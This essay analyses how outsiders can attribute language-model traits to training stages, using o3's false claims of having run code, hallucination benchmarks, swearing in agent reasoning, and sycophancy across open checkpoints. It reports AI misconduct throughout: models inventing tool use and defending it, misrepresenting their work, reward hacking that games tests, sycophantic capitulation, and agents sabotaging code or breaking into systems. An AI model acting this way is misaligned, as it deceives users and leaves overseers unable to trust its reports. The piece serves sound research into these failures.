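A training history can break these assumptions and still produce the same four percentages. Suppose the company left its capability RL unchanged, but a new base model raised the trait by 2 points in both siblings. The company also gave the reasoning model new SFT examples, written by an older model that often claimed to have double-checked its work, and these added 8 points. The calculation would still give 8 points as the effect of capability RL, although the true effect was zero.

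The comparison can also underestimate the effect. Suppose new capability RL raised the trait by 12 points in the reasoning model, and the company then trained the new plain model on some of the reasoning model's answers, which raised the plain model's trait by 4 points. If a shared change lowered the trait by 2 points in both, the plain model would go from 10% to 12% and the reasoning model from 14% to 24%. Subtracting the plain model's change from the reasoning model's would give an estimate of 8 points, a third below the true 12. This kind of transfer between model lines does happen. In the system card for GPT-4.5, a large plain model, OpenAI (2025) mentions new techniques for training larger models on data derived from smaller ones.

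The estimate also depends on whether shared changes add points to a rate or multiply it. The plain model's rate rose by a fifth, from 10% to 12%. If shared changes multiply rates, they would have raised the reasoning model's rate from 14% to 16.8%, leaving 7.2 points unexplained, compared with 8 if they add points. The two estimates are close because the siblings started at similar rates, but they can differ widely if one started at 2% and the other at 40%.

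The result also combines the sampling error of all four rates. With 400 prompts per model and no pairing by prompt, the standard error in this example would be about 3.5 points, and the 95% interval would run from about 1 to 15 points. Pairing the models' results by prompt usually narrows the interval.

Two checks can expose a bad comparison. The tester can repeat the calculation on an earlier pair of updates with no reported change in capability RL, if the company released one. They can also repeat it on a trait that capability RL has no obvious reason to affect, such as how the model greets people. A large result in either case suggests that the siblings don't normally change together.

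OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) provides real figures for this kind of comparison. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the rate of false answers fell from 52% for GPT-4o to 47% for its successor, gpt-5-main. Among the reasoning models, it fell from 46% for o3 to 40% for gpt-5-thinking, only one percentage point more. Even that difference is unreliable, because OpenAI had reported a rate of 51% for o3 four months earlier. OpenAI notes that it takes comparison values from the latest versions of its live models. It also describes the newer models as successors without saying that they share a base model or any training data with the older ones.

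### Transluce's study of o3

The best-known attempt by outsiders to explain a trait through comparisons of this kind is *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, which the nonprofit research lab Transluce published in April 2025. It concerns models that OpenAI has long since replaced. The researchers found that o3, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, often claimed to have run code that it had no means of running. When users questioned the claim, o3 tended to defend it with further invented details.

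Transluce compared five dated snapshots to learn whether other models did the same. Three were from OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models: o1-2024-12-17, o3-mini-2025-01-31 and the pre-release o3. The other two were non-reasoning models, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 and a snapshot of GPT-4o.

A conversation counted if the model claimed to have used a code tool. None of the models had one, so every such claim was false. This is a good grading rule because the judge can recognize the claim without checking any facts. The o-series models made these claims more often than the GPT models. Transluce warned against generalizing from the rates, which came from conversations designed to draw out the behavior.

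This comparison of siblings has the weaknesses described above, since the o-series and GPT models could have differed in their base models, SFT data and preference training as well as in capability RL. The five snapshots would also allow a difference-in-differences estimate that compares the change from o1 to o3 with the change from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. But that estimate would isolate the effect of capability RL only if OpenAI's other changes were the same in both lines, and nothing public suggests they were.

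Transluce offered two explanations specific to reasoning models, though others fit the same results. One was outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct final answer regardless of what the model says about how it got there. The other was that o-series models lose access to their reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation.

### Testing the explanations for o3's false claims

Outcome-based reinforcement learning can leave false claims about running code in place if nothing in training penalizes them, and it may even make them more common if they make answers more convincing to a grader. Several people publicly proposed versions of this idea at the time. Mowshowitz quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who blamed o3's odd fabrications on "softer verification functions", meaning rewards for tasks whose answers a program can't check strictly.

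Later experiments on open models give the idea some support. Yin and colleagues saw invented tools become more common during reinforcement learning, which the comparison of finished models could not show. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) also reports more false statements in the reasoning of models given outcome-driven training. But the effect in Yin and colleagues' tool-use experiment was small without reasoning, and Bottman and Oblomkov's results show that the same kind of training can make a model more honest under a different reward. "Outcome-based reinforcement learning" is therefore too broad to be the cause. The explanation has to specify which false claims the rewards allowed, but outsiders had no access to o3's rewards.

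If a user asks o3 how it arrived at a number in its previous answer, the model no longer has the reasoning that produced the number, so it may write a plausible account of what it could have done. This would be a deployment-layer cause, like the bug that discarded Claude Code's earlier reasoning, although training could still determine whether the model answers "I don't know" instead.

The explanation predicts that false claims will appear mainly in answers to follow-up questions, so a tester can compare first replies with later ones. The tester can also ask the model to show its working in the visible answer, which stays in the conversation, and check whether later claims become more accurate. This second comparison is harder to interpret because writing out the working can also change the answer.

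Discarded reasoning can't explain every false claim. In Yin and colleagues' test, the model invents tools in response to a single request, before there is any earlier reasoning to lose. Mowshowitz also quotes a user looking for somewhere to eat oatmeal. Within eight seconds, o3 claimed to have made several phone calls to confirm details about a café. Losing its earlier reasoning might explain why o3 later defended such a claim, but not why it made the claim.

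**Testing without tools.** OpenAI (2025) introduced o3 and the smaller o4-mini as models that combine reasoning with "full tool capabilities", including Python and web browsing. A model trained with a working Python tool can truthfully write during training that it ran some code. If a tester then removes the tool, the same sentence becomes false. If this explanation is right, Transluce measured a mismatch between training and testing more than a general tendency to fabricate.

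One way to check the explanation is to give the model a real code tool and compare its claims with the log of what it ran. If the explanation is right, the model should make few false claims about code when the tool works, and few false claims about things that were never tools in training, such as phone calls. The oatmeal example counts against the second prediction, as does the experiment with grade-school mathematics, in which a model began to invent tools without any training on them. Neither result comes from a controlled test of o3, and tool training could still have made the problem worse.

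People often write online that they ran some code on their laptop or spent a weekend reading about a subject, and a base model learns during pretraining to continue text in this way. An assistant that hasn't fully learned what it can and can't do may therefore improvise details of a human life. This could explain claims that no user would believe and that don't benefit the model.

The improvisation explanation also fits cases where models invent tools before any reasoning training, as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did on 62.5% of Yin and colleagues' requests. But improvisation alone doesn't explain why the o-series did worse than the GPT models, since both learned from human text. Perhaps ordinary post-training suppresses the habit, and either the o-series received less of that training or capability RL later undid some of its effect. In the latter case, pretraining and capability RL would both have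 contributed, so neither alone would be the cause.

A tester could separate improvisation from reward-seeking by sorting the false claims into two kinds: those that make an answer look more reliable, such as "I ran the tests and they passed," and those that don't, such as "I read this over the weekend." A careless grader might reward the first kind. If rewards were responsible, the first kind should be much more common in the reasoning model than in its non-reasoning counterpart, while the second kind should be about equally common in both. If improvisation were responsible, both kinds should be more common in the reasoning model. A persona prompt stating that the assistant is a program without a body or tools would also help, though it might suppress both kinds of claim just by reminding the model of the facts.

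None of these explanations alone fits all the evidence. The evidence is solid that the reasoning models made more false claims about tools, at least in those five snapshots and those conversations. Attributing the difference to outcome-based reinforcement learning was a reasonable hypothesis. Later work on small open models made it more plausible but didn't test it on o3 itself.

### What the PersonQA results add

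In OpenAI's tests, the answer depends heavily on the kind of fabrication. PersonQA tests models on publicly available facts about people. OpenAI's April 2025 system card reported hallucination rates of 33% for o3, 48% for o4-mini and 16% for o1, and the o3-mini system card reported 14.8% for that model. Commentators often cite the doubling from o1 to o3 as evidence that more reinforcement learning leads to more fabrication.

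The accuracy figures complicate that reading. If both rates are shares of all the questions, whatever remains is the share on which the model gave no answer. The last two columns follow from that assumption:

| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | No answer | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o3-mini | 21.7% | 14.8% | 63.5% | 41% |
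| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 52% | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 | 78% | 19% | 3% | 20% |

The table combines figures from three system cards, and they aren't perfectly comparable. For example, the GPT-4.5 card lists o1's hallucination rate as 20% instead of 16%.

o3 attempted 29 more questions per hundred than o1, giving 12 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones. OpenAI likewise wrote that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and said it needed more research to understand the cause. If o3 had attempted that many questions but got the same share of them wrong as o1, its hallucination rate would have been about 23%. Answering more questions can therefore account for about 7 of the 17 percentage points, and perhaps more, because the additional questions were probably harder.

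o3-mini had the lowest hallucination rate mainly because it declined to answer most of the questions. When it did answer, it was wrong more often than o3. Its caution also didn't extend to SimpleQA, where OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* reports a hallucination rate of 80.3%, the worst of the four models compared. A single trait called "hallucination" would therefore rank the same model first on one test and last on another.

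On PersonQA, both models released in April 2025 left far fewer questions unanswered than the earlier model of their type. The share fell from 37% for o1 to 8% for o3, and from 63.5% for o3-mini to 16% for o4-mini, which suggests a change common to both releases. Rewarding correct guesses without penalizing wrong ones would have this effect, as would new SFT examples with fewer refusals. Training with web search might too, since a model that can look people up has little reason to decline a question. PersonQA can't be used to distinguish between these causes.

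GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, hallucinated more on PersonQA than any of the four reasoning models, so extensive capability RL isn't necessary for this kind of fabrication. In *Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?*, the blogger treelli noticed that GPT-4o was also refusing less and hallucinating more, and concluded that the cause was something earlier in OpenAI's training that GPT-4.5 had not gone through. But GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model at the time and had more factual knowledge, with 78% of its answers correct, so its low hallucination rate doesn't show that its training left out a harmful step.

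GPT-4o did worse than o3 on invented facts about people, but the o-series did worse than the GPT models on false claims about running code. An explanation for one behavior therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the other, even within a single model.

### What later models show

Four months after releasing o3, OpenAI acknowledged that the model would sometimes "make false claims about actions it had taken". According to the GPT-5 card, a model can learn such deception from deceptive text in pretraining or from reinforcement learning that rewards it for misleading a fallible grader. OpenAI didn't say how much each had contributed to o3's behavior.

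For gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI set tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, including some with broken tools, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Deceptive responses then became much rarer than with o3:

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle that the model can't remove | 47% | 17% |
| Web tasks with broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
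| Questions about an image that isn't there | 87% | 9% |

Yin and colleagues found that DPO reduced how often the model invented tools but also made it substantially less useful. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes this as a trade-off with no known resolution. OpenAI's results suggest that training models to reason doesn't inevitably cause this trade-off. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave false answers to 26% of questions, compared with 75% for o4-mini, while its accuracy fell only from 24% to 22%. Almost all of the drop in false answers came from the newer model declining to answer more often.

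These results count strongly against the claim that more capability RL always means more fabrication. They are weaker evidence about where o3's habit came from, because a reward for honest admissions would suppress it whether it began in pretraining or in reinforcement learning. OpenAI also changed other things between the two models, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the new rewards.

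In the September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra and failed ten times as often to admit that its search tool was missing. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard developer prompt that its products use to discourage such behavior, so that prompt can't explain the differences. The Next Web (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 12.2% for Sol to 4.2% for Astra.

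An outsider would still struggle to credit any one training stage. OpenAI describes alignment changes throughout Astra's training, from what went into the pretraining data to how reinforcement learning was graded. Factual errors fell especially sharply at low reasoning settings. That pattern fits a better base model or better training for short answers at least as well as it fits new capability RL. Turning reasoning off completely would help test this, but OpenAI has no plans to offer that setting for Astra.

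## Reading patterns across developers

Comparing one developer's models can't easily show which change caused a trait, because the developer usually changes several things at once. Other developers change different things at different times. If several developers adopt a training method and the same trait then appears in their models, the method is more likely to be the cause, because otherwise several unrelated sets of changes would have had to produce the same trait.

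### How strong the inference is

Bayes' rule shows how much such a pattern should change a tester's mind. If M is the claim that the method causes the trait and E is the observed pattern, then

odds of M after seeing E = odds of M before × P(E given M)/P(E given not M)

In a hypothetical industry of six developers, three have adopted a new training method, and the trait appears only in their models. There are 20 ways to pick three developers from six, so if the method is irrelevant, the three with the trait will be the three adopters one time in 20. If the pattern would appear 60% of the time when the method does cause the trait, the likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.05 = 12. A tester who had given a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that the method causes the trait should now give it odds of 12 to 9, or 57%.

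A match is more likely to happen by luck when there are fewer developers. With four developers and two adopters, it would happen one time in six, and the same tester would end up only 29% confident.

The evidence that a training method causes a trait is stronger when developers adopt the method at different times. If four developers adopt it in four different quarters and the trait shows up in each one's next release, the order of adoption and the order of appearance would match by chance one time in 24. If all four adopt it in the same quarter, anything else that changed across the industry that quarter could explain the trait equally well. A developer that never adopts the method is also a useful comparison, especially if its models are otherwise similar. It also helps if the trait grows with the amount of training, although closed developers rarely publish amounts.

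These calculations assume that the tester knows who adopted the method and when. Outsiders usually have to infer both from announcements, and models are released an unknown number of weeks after training. The tester should also name the method before looking at the pattern. Dozens of practices spread through the industry every year, and anyone who searches them after noticing a trait will probably find one whose adopters match the pattern.

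### Shared data and distillation

The calculation also treats the developers as independent, which they aren't. They pretrain on much of the same web text and may buy training tasks from the same vendors. Some also use distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model and can pass on that model's traits.

Suppose two of the three adopters in the six-developer example had trained on the third one's outputs. The trait may then have arisen only once, leaving one independent adopter to compare with three non-adopters. That match would occur by chance one time in four, so the tester would put the probability that the method caused the trait at 21% instead of 57%. Distillation can also hide a real effect. If a non-adopter trains on an adopter's outputs, its model may pick up the trait, making the method look irrelevant.

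Filtering a model's outputs before training on them doesn't reliably keep its traits out of the new model. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, a 2026 essay on why models misbehave, describes an experiment called "Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels". Researchers collected a model's solutions to Python problems under a system prompt that allowed it to write special cases for incorrect tests. They removed every solution that contained such special cases and trained a model on the rest, without the system prompt. The new model still gamed tests far more often than the baseline. A company could therefore import a trait from another developer's model, or from its own older models, even after screening the text for that trait.

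### Swearing in reasoning text

In November 2026, the benchmarking company Vals AI published *Who Else Gives a F\*ck?*, an unusually large comparison across developers based on a search for swear words in the reasoning and messages of 102 models. The data covered 200,353 runs on 21 benchmarks, where a run is one attempt at a task by a model working as an agent. Fourteen of the models swore, all of them released on or after July 16, 2026. The 44 models released before that date produced no swearing in 60,949 runs.

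TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) describes the 14 models as "trained after July 2026". But the dates in the data are release dates, and a model released on July 16 had finished most or all of its training before that day.

Connor Frank, who wrote the report, told reporters that he doesn't fully understand the cause. He tentatively attributes it to laboratories now training models on harder tasks. A model working on a hard problem reaches more dead ends, where frustrated language from its pretraining text may resurface. In *Sweary AI*, Wilton (2026) gives the explanation as training on longer agentic tasks.

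Two Vals AI comparisons of an older and a newer model on the same benchmarks count against the explanation that newer models swear more because of harder tests rather than harder training. On Terminal-Bench 4, MiMo V2.6 Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, swore in 19 of 198 runs, and its predecessor, MiMo V2.5 Pro, in none of 198. On Code Migration, the newer model swore in 42 of 260 runs and the older one in none of 140.

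Newer models also write far more reasoning, which gives them more chances to swear. V2.5 Pro swore in none of its 338 runs, but at V2.6 Pro's rates it would have sworn in about 42. A count of zero has at least a 5% chance only if the expected count is about 3 or lower. If swearing rises in proportion to the amount of text, length alone could explain the zero only if V2.5 Pro wrote about one-fourteenth as much as V2.6 Pro, or less. That would be a large gap for two consecutive models, so something in Xiaomi's training probably changed how often its models swear.

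But swearing may not be proportional to run length. Vals AI's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026), an earlier post about a Thinking Machines model, found no "fuck" in any run shorter than 100 steps, and 95 of the 112 steps containing the word came in the second half of a run. MiMo V2.6 Pro wrote it mostly in the first half, often within a few dozen steps. The explanation that long, exhausting tasks lead to swearing therefore fits Inkling 2 Small better than MiMo.

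**Unequal access to reasoning.** Vals AI could search only the text it received. Of the 44 older models, 23 supplied less than 20 million characters of reasoning each, too little for a meaningful comparison. The other 21, with 38,080 runs, can be compared with 37 newer models that supplied as much text. Some APIs return only a summary of the reasoning, which would probably omit the swearing. The list of 14 includes no models from OpenAI or Anthropic, which could reflect their training or just what their APIs return. TechSpot also cites a December 2025 bug report in which Claude swore at a broken coding challenge, so the habit began before July 2026.

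**Success rates.** According to TechSpot, runs with profanity succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 39% for all runs. The 12% appears to come from only 33 runs, in which a model other than Inkling 2 Small wrote "fuck" and for which Vals AI had success-or-failure grades. Of these, 29 failed. Four successes in 33 give a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 27%, even if the runs are independent.

The two rates also cover different tasks. MiMo V2.6 Pro wrote the word in 27 runs, more than all the other models in this subset combined, and 13 of those runs came from ProgramBench, where a model rebuilds a program from scratch. The 39% is an average that includes many other tasks. If 27 of the 33 runs were on tasks that models solve 8% of the time, and the other six were on tasks they solve 30% of the time, the expected success rate would be 12% even if swearing were unrelated to failure. For Inkling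 2 Small, 46 of 48 graded runs with the word failed, but so did about 75% of all its graded runs. Vals AI concluded that swearing didn't predict failure in that model. A fair test would compare runs of similar length by the same model on the same task.

The pattern across developers doesn't fit the harder-training explanation very well. If developers in general had moved to harder tasks, swearing should have become common. But at least 23 of the 37 newer models with plenty of readable reasoning never swore, and only three models, from two developers, swore in more than 2% of their runs. Either training tasks differ greatly between developers, or some other choice matters more, such as whether a developer penalizes crude language in reasoning or which reasoning examples it uses in supervised fine-tuning.

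The 14 models aren't all independent, because Ember-1, from Fireworks, is a modified version of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Fireworks trained Ember-1 to match K3 while using about 40% fewer reasoning tokens. Ember-1 swore in 1.8% of its runs, against 0.5% for K3. This is some evidence that Fireworks' additional training, rather than longer reasoning, encouraged the habit, although the two models' runs may have covered different tasks.

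Less obvious copying might show up in shared quirks. In the lines that Vals AI quotes, MiMo V2.6 Pro and Ember-1 both write a row of three crosses when a check fails, and MiMo V2.6 Pro and Inkling 2 Small both sometimes censor their own swearing. These quotations are too few to establish copying, but a tester with the full logs could count such habits in all 102 models and see whether they cluster among the ones that swear.

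### Fifty older findings on newer models

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) looked for trends in many traits at once. They took 50 widely cited findings about language models and repeated each setup on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to effect size by release date, where 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper and 0 means it has disappeared. They classified a finding as expired if the trend had fallen to 0.2 or less by September 2026.

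| Result | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% |
| Persists | 8 | 16% |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% |

The three stronger effects are judge models' preference for their own outputs, a failure to pick random numbers evenly, and a form of sycophancy in which a model's praise follows the user's stated preference. Some coverage reported this specific effect as a general rise in flattery. One example is Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more").

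Other results in the study show the opposite trend. Six of the 11 findings on sycophancy and deception expired, including the tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. Any proposed cause has to explain both trends, and "more preference training makes models sycophantic" doesn't, because it predicts that both behaviors should have grown. One narrower explanation that could fit is that capability RL rewarded models for keeping correct answers while preference training continued to reward agreeable feedback. Queen and Zou's data can't test this, because release date is a proxy for everything that changed between 2024 and 2026.

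A trend across a mixed group of models can appear when no developer has changed anything. Suppose one company's models always show an effect of 0.8 and another's always show 1.4. If most of the older models come from the first company and most of the newer ones from the second, the fitted line will rise. To learn about causes, a tester would need a separate trend for each developer and the dates when each one changed its training.

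A finding that has expired on one test may also persist on a harder one. *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure* (Huang, 2026) used a language model to play a mistaken user who kept arguing for up to 25 turns. All seven models tested gave in more often as the conversation grew longer. Newer models may have improved at resisting a single challenge but not much at resisting a long series of them.

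Judge models increasingly favor their own outputs, which matters for comparisons between companies. A judge from one developer may also favor that developer's other models, so a tester should use judges from several developers and check that the ranking doesn't depend on the choice of judge.

### When developers move in opposite directions

A trait sometimes declines in one developer's models while rising in another's. In August 2025, the research organization FAR.AI released a test of whether models will try to persuade someone of claims ranging from harmless opinions to support for terrorism. In a February follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested newer models from three companies. On the plainly harmful topics, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts to persuade, continuing a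 decline from earlier models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A cause common to all three companies, such as more capability RL or newer web text, can't explain this divergence by itself, but it could have contributed. For example, training that makes models follow instructions more closely might have raised compliance in all three companies' models, while OpenAI and Anthropic added enough refusal training to cancel the effect. Kowal and colleagues conclude that keeping the rates low takes deliberate post-training and evaluation.

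Results from Google's other models suggest that the cause is specific to the developer, and perhaps to the individual release. The rate of attempted persuasion on harmful topics swung widely between successive Gemini Pro snapshots, with no overall trend. Gemini 2.0 Flash attempted persuasion on nearly all of these topics, but Gemini 3 Flash did so less often than Gemini 3 Pro. A steady increase in some kind of training would be unlikely to produce such an irregular sequence.

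Whether Gemini 3 Pro is worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro depends on which reasoning settings a tester treats as equivalent. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was about 90% with low reasoning and about 25% with high reasoning, the latter better than the 35% reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at every setting. The prompt's wording mattered less. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was still 75% after the removal of two sentences, including an instruction to persuade as if its life depended on it.

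Models from different developers also differ in areas other than persuasion. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between values in published behavior specifications. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI prioritized these values differently.

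### Does more reinforcement learning explain recent misconduct?

In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' computer systems while working on test tasks. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes further failures by frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A popular explanation online for all these failures is too much reinforcement learning. Its proponents argue that models improve fastest on tasks at the edge of their ability, which they usually fail. On such tasks, they argue, attention to anything except the score makes success less likely, so training gradually replaces a model's other concerns with a drive to finish the task. They point out that every major laboratory trains this way and that models from more than one of them misbehave. They propose using less reinforcement learning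 and easier tasks.

This comparison across developers is weak evidence because every leading laboratory used the method and they all expanded it at about the same time. Misconduct also has not always risen from one model to the next. OpenAI found less deception in gpt-5-thinking than in o3 in its tests, and less in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol.

*Simulated Users & Sad AIs* offers the best reply, attributing the problem mainly to what training tasks reward. Some tasks can be passed only by cheating. The essay cites an audit in which OpenAI found that 18.8% of the tasks it examined in a coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, had tests for features that the instructions never mentioned. A model trained on such tasks would learn to look for the tests. Other tasks have no simulated user the model could tell that it is stuck, so they reward only persistence. If several companies bought tasks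 with these flaws, their models could share the trait even if the companies did very different amounts of reinforcement learning.

The two explanations overlap, because hard tasks make a flawed grader more damaging. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds honestly and *h* the chance that it succeeds by cheating. The share of rewarded attempts that cheated is

*h*/(*p* + *h*)

If *h* is 1%, cheating accounts for about 4% of rewarded attempts when *p* is 25%, but 40% when *p* is 1.5%. Easier tasks would reduce that share, as the popular argument claims. But if nobody can fool the grader, *h* is zero and cheating accounts for none of the rewarded attempts, no matter how hard the tasks are.

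Difficult tasks might do harm even with a perfect grader. The essay also suggests that models spend much of their training in a state that functions like desperation, and that rewarding the attempts that eventually succeed strengthens this state along with the solution. The filtered-solutions experiment shows that something similar can happen in fine-tuning. The essay presents its explanations as guesses and acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that simulated users are as inconsistent as it assumes.

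Outsiders can test part of this. If training rewarded giving up only on short tasks, a model should readily admit failure when a task proves impossible after five steps, but much less readily when it proves impossible after 500. A tester could build two versions of each task, one where the missing file or broken tool appears early and one where it appears late, and run both on models from several companies. A general drive to finish tasks should produce misconduct in both versions. A large difference between versions in only some companies' models would suggest that the companies' training tasks differ, although long conversations can change a model's behavior for other reasons, as Huang found with sycophancy.

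## Testing stage attribution on open models with released checkpoints

Testers who attribute a closed model's trait to one training stage rarely find out whether they were right. A few developers of open models release a checkpoint after every stage, so researchers can measure a trait at each one and compare the results with what they would have concluded from the finished model alone.

Sycophancy suits this test because it is commonly attributed to preference training. According to *Don't Blame The Preferences*, many papers repeat this explanation, but few have tested it against earlier stages of training.

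### Nine comparisons in three open models

For *Don't Blame The Preferences* (November 2026), researchers at Yale and Duke tested SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base. All three go through SFT and then preference training, by DPO for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 and by a related method called APO for SmolLM3. Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 finish with capability RL. The researchers used three tests:

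- SycEval has 500 mathematics questions and 500 medical ones. When a model answers correctly, another language model writes rebuttals that argue for a specific wrong answer, some of them with an invented citation. The score is the share of rebuttals that turn a correct answer into an incorrect one.
- The opinion test describes a user with a stated view on politics, philosophy or language research and asks the model to choose between two positions. The score is the share of responses that side with the user, so 50% is neutral.
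- ELEPHANT consists of requests for personal advice and statements with built-in assumptions. A judge model checks whether each response validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing.

In all nine comparisons (three models on three tests), the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained one. Preference training raised the score in four comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it in four others. The average change across all nine was 0.3 points.

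A small change in an average score can hide large changes in specific behaviors. DPO raised Olmo 3's ELEPHANT score by 4 points. On online forum posts whose authors the forum judged to be in the wrong, it raised validation by 14 points and indirectness by 18, and lowered acceptance of the user's framing by 17. Of these three figures, only the one for validation counts toward the ELEPHANT score.

The researchers also looked for a cause in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers, and measured how strongly training examples activate it. SFT and preference examples scored about equally in SmolLM3, and neither type scored consistently higher in the other two models. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT. This evidence is weaker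 than the test scores. Olmo 3's top dataset consists of arithmetic problems about people such as a farmer named Mr. Johnson, so the direction may partly track a personal or friendly style.

### Why another study found the opposite in Olmo 3

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (August 2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B became far more sycophantic during DPO. Researchers at Stanford and Columbia asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions and challenged each correct answer. Their main result uses 11 challenges that offer no alternative, such as "That's wrong! Try again." They also tried six that name a wrong option, such as "But isn't the answer B?" The table shows how often Olmo 3 switched to a wrong answer, with its SycEval scores for comparison:

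| Type of challenge | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names no alternative | 12.5% | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| Names a wrong option | 97.5% | 96.7% | 94.5% |
| SycEval rebuttals | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |

The wording of the challenge explains much of the disagreement. When the user named a wrong option, Olmo 3 gave in almost every time after SFT, so DPO had little room to raise the rate. Every SycEval rebuttal also names a wrong answer. The SFT score is 95% of the DPO score on SycEval, but only 40% on the challenges that name no alternative.

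The studies differ in other ways that could matter. Half of SycEval's rebuttals come before the question, when the model has no answer to abandon. All 49 models in the Stanford and Columbia study answered the multiple-choice questions correctly, so Olmo 3 was probably confident in those answers. SycEval challenges each checkpoint on the questions that checkpoint answered correctly, so the set of questions changes from stage to stage.

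The tests also differ in scoring, since the multiple-choice test accepts a single letter, while SycEval lets the model write a full reply and uses a judge model to grade it, which adds the judge's errors. In a full reply, a model may work through a mathematics problem again and recover the right answer. Even within SycEval, DPO raised Olmo 3's rate on mathematics from 46.9% to 53.5% and lowered it on medicine from 86.7% to 82.2%.

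Both teams found that Tülu 3 gave in less often after DPO. The rate fell from 50.9% to 45.1% on SycEval and from 11.4% to 7.0% on the challenges that name no alternative. DPO therefore doesn't have one fixed effect on this trait.

Comparing checkpoints shows when a trait changed. To find out why, the Stanford and Columbia researchers retrained the models with different preference data. In about half of Olmo 3's preference pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one, with no rater involved. On the challenges that name no alternative, Qwen3-32B gave up correct answers 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6% of the time.

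DPO on those pairs alone raised Olmo 3's rate from 12.5% to more than a third. When the researchers reversed the labels, so that DPO favored the small model's responses, the rate fell to 0.6%. The reversal also damaged the model, lowering its accuracy on the full set of questions from 56% to 39%, but the contrast is still strong evidence that the choice of models used to generate the responses mattered.

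They then tried 15 pairs of writers. If *s*ᴄ is how often the preferred writer gives in and *s*ʀ is how often the rejected writer does, the quantity

ln(*s*ᴄ/*s*ʀ)

accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models. It is ln(13.6/0.6) = 3.1 for the original Qwen pair. For Llama models with rates of 44.9% and 26.3%, it is only 0.5, and the model trained on their responses gave in just 13.8% of the time, although its preferred writer was far more sycophantic than Qwen3-32B. This makes sense because DPO teaches whatever distinguishes the preferred responses from the rejected ones. Plain SFT on the preferred responses produced less than half of DPO's increase.

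Reading the data would not have revealed the cause. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 examples had a user correcting a fact, and the preferred responses, as rated by a judge model, agreed with the user's view slightly less often than the rejected ones. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs didn't reduce the trait. Someone who attributed Olmo 3's behavior to preference training because raters like agreement would have been right about the stage but wrong about the reason.

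### How far a claim pushes and how firmly the model holds its answer

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that researchers disagree partly because they use "sycophancy" for two behaviors. In deference, the user's claim comes with the question and influences the model's answer. In capitulation, the model answers first, then drops its answer when the user objects. They tested both behaviors in 13 checkpoints of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, drawn from five lineages, using four sets of multiple-choice questions.

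They also separate influence from firmness. Before the user makes any claim, the model prefers its own answer to the wrong one by some margin, which they call the gap:

gap = ln *p*(own answer) − ln *p*(named wrong answer)

The push is the amount by which the user's claim shrinks the gap. The answer flips to the wrong option only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. In this invented example, the correct answer is A and the user says, "I think the answer is B":

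| | Base model | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A before the claim | 60% | 95% |
| Probability of B before the claim | 20% | 1% |
| Gap before the claim | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| Push | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Gap after the claim | −0.9 | 1.6 |
| Answer after the claim | B | A |

After the claim, the base model is about two and a half times as likely to answer B as A, while the released model is still nearly five times as likely to answer A as B. The claim influenced the released model more, but a test that counts only changed answers would rate that model as less sycophantic.

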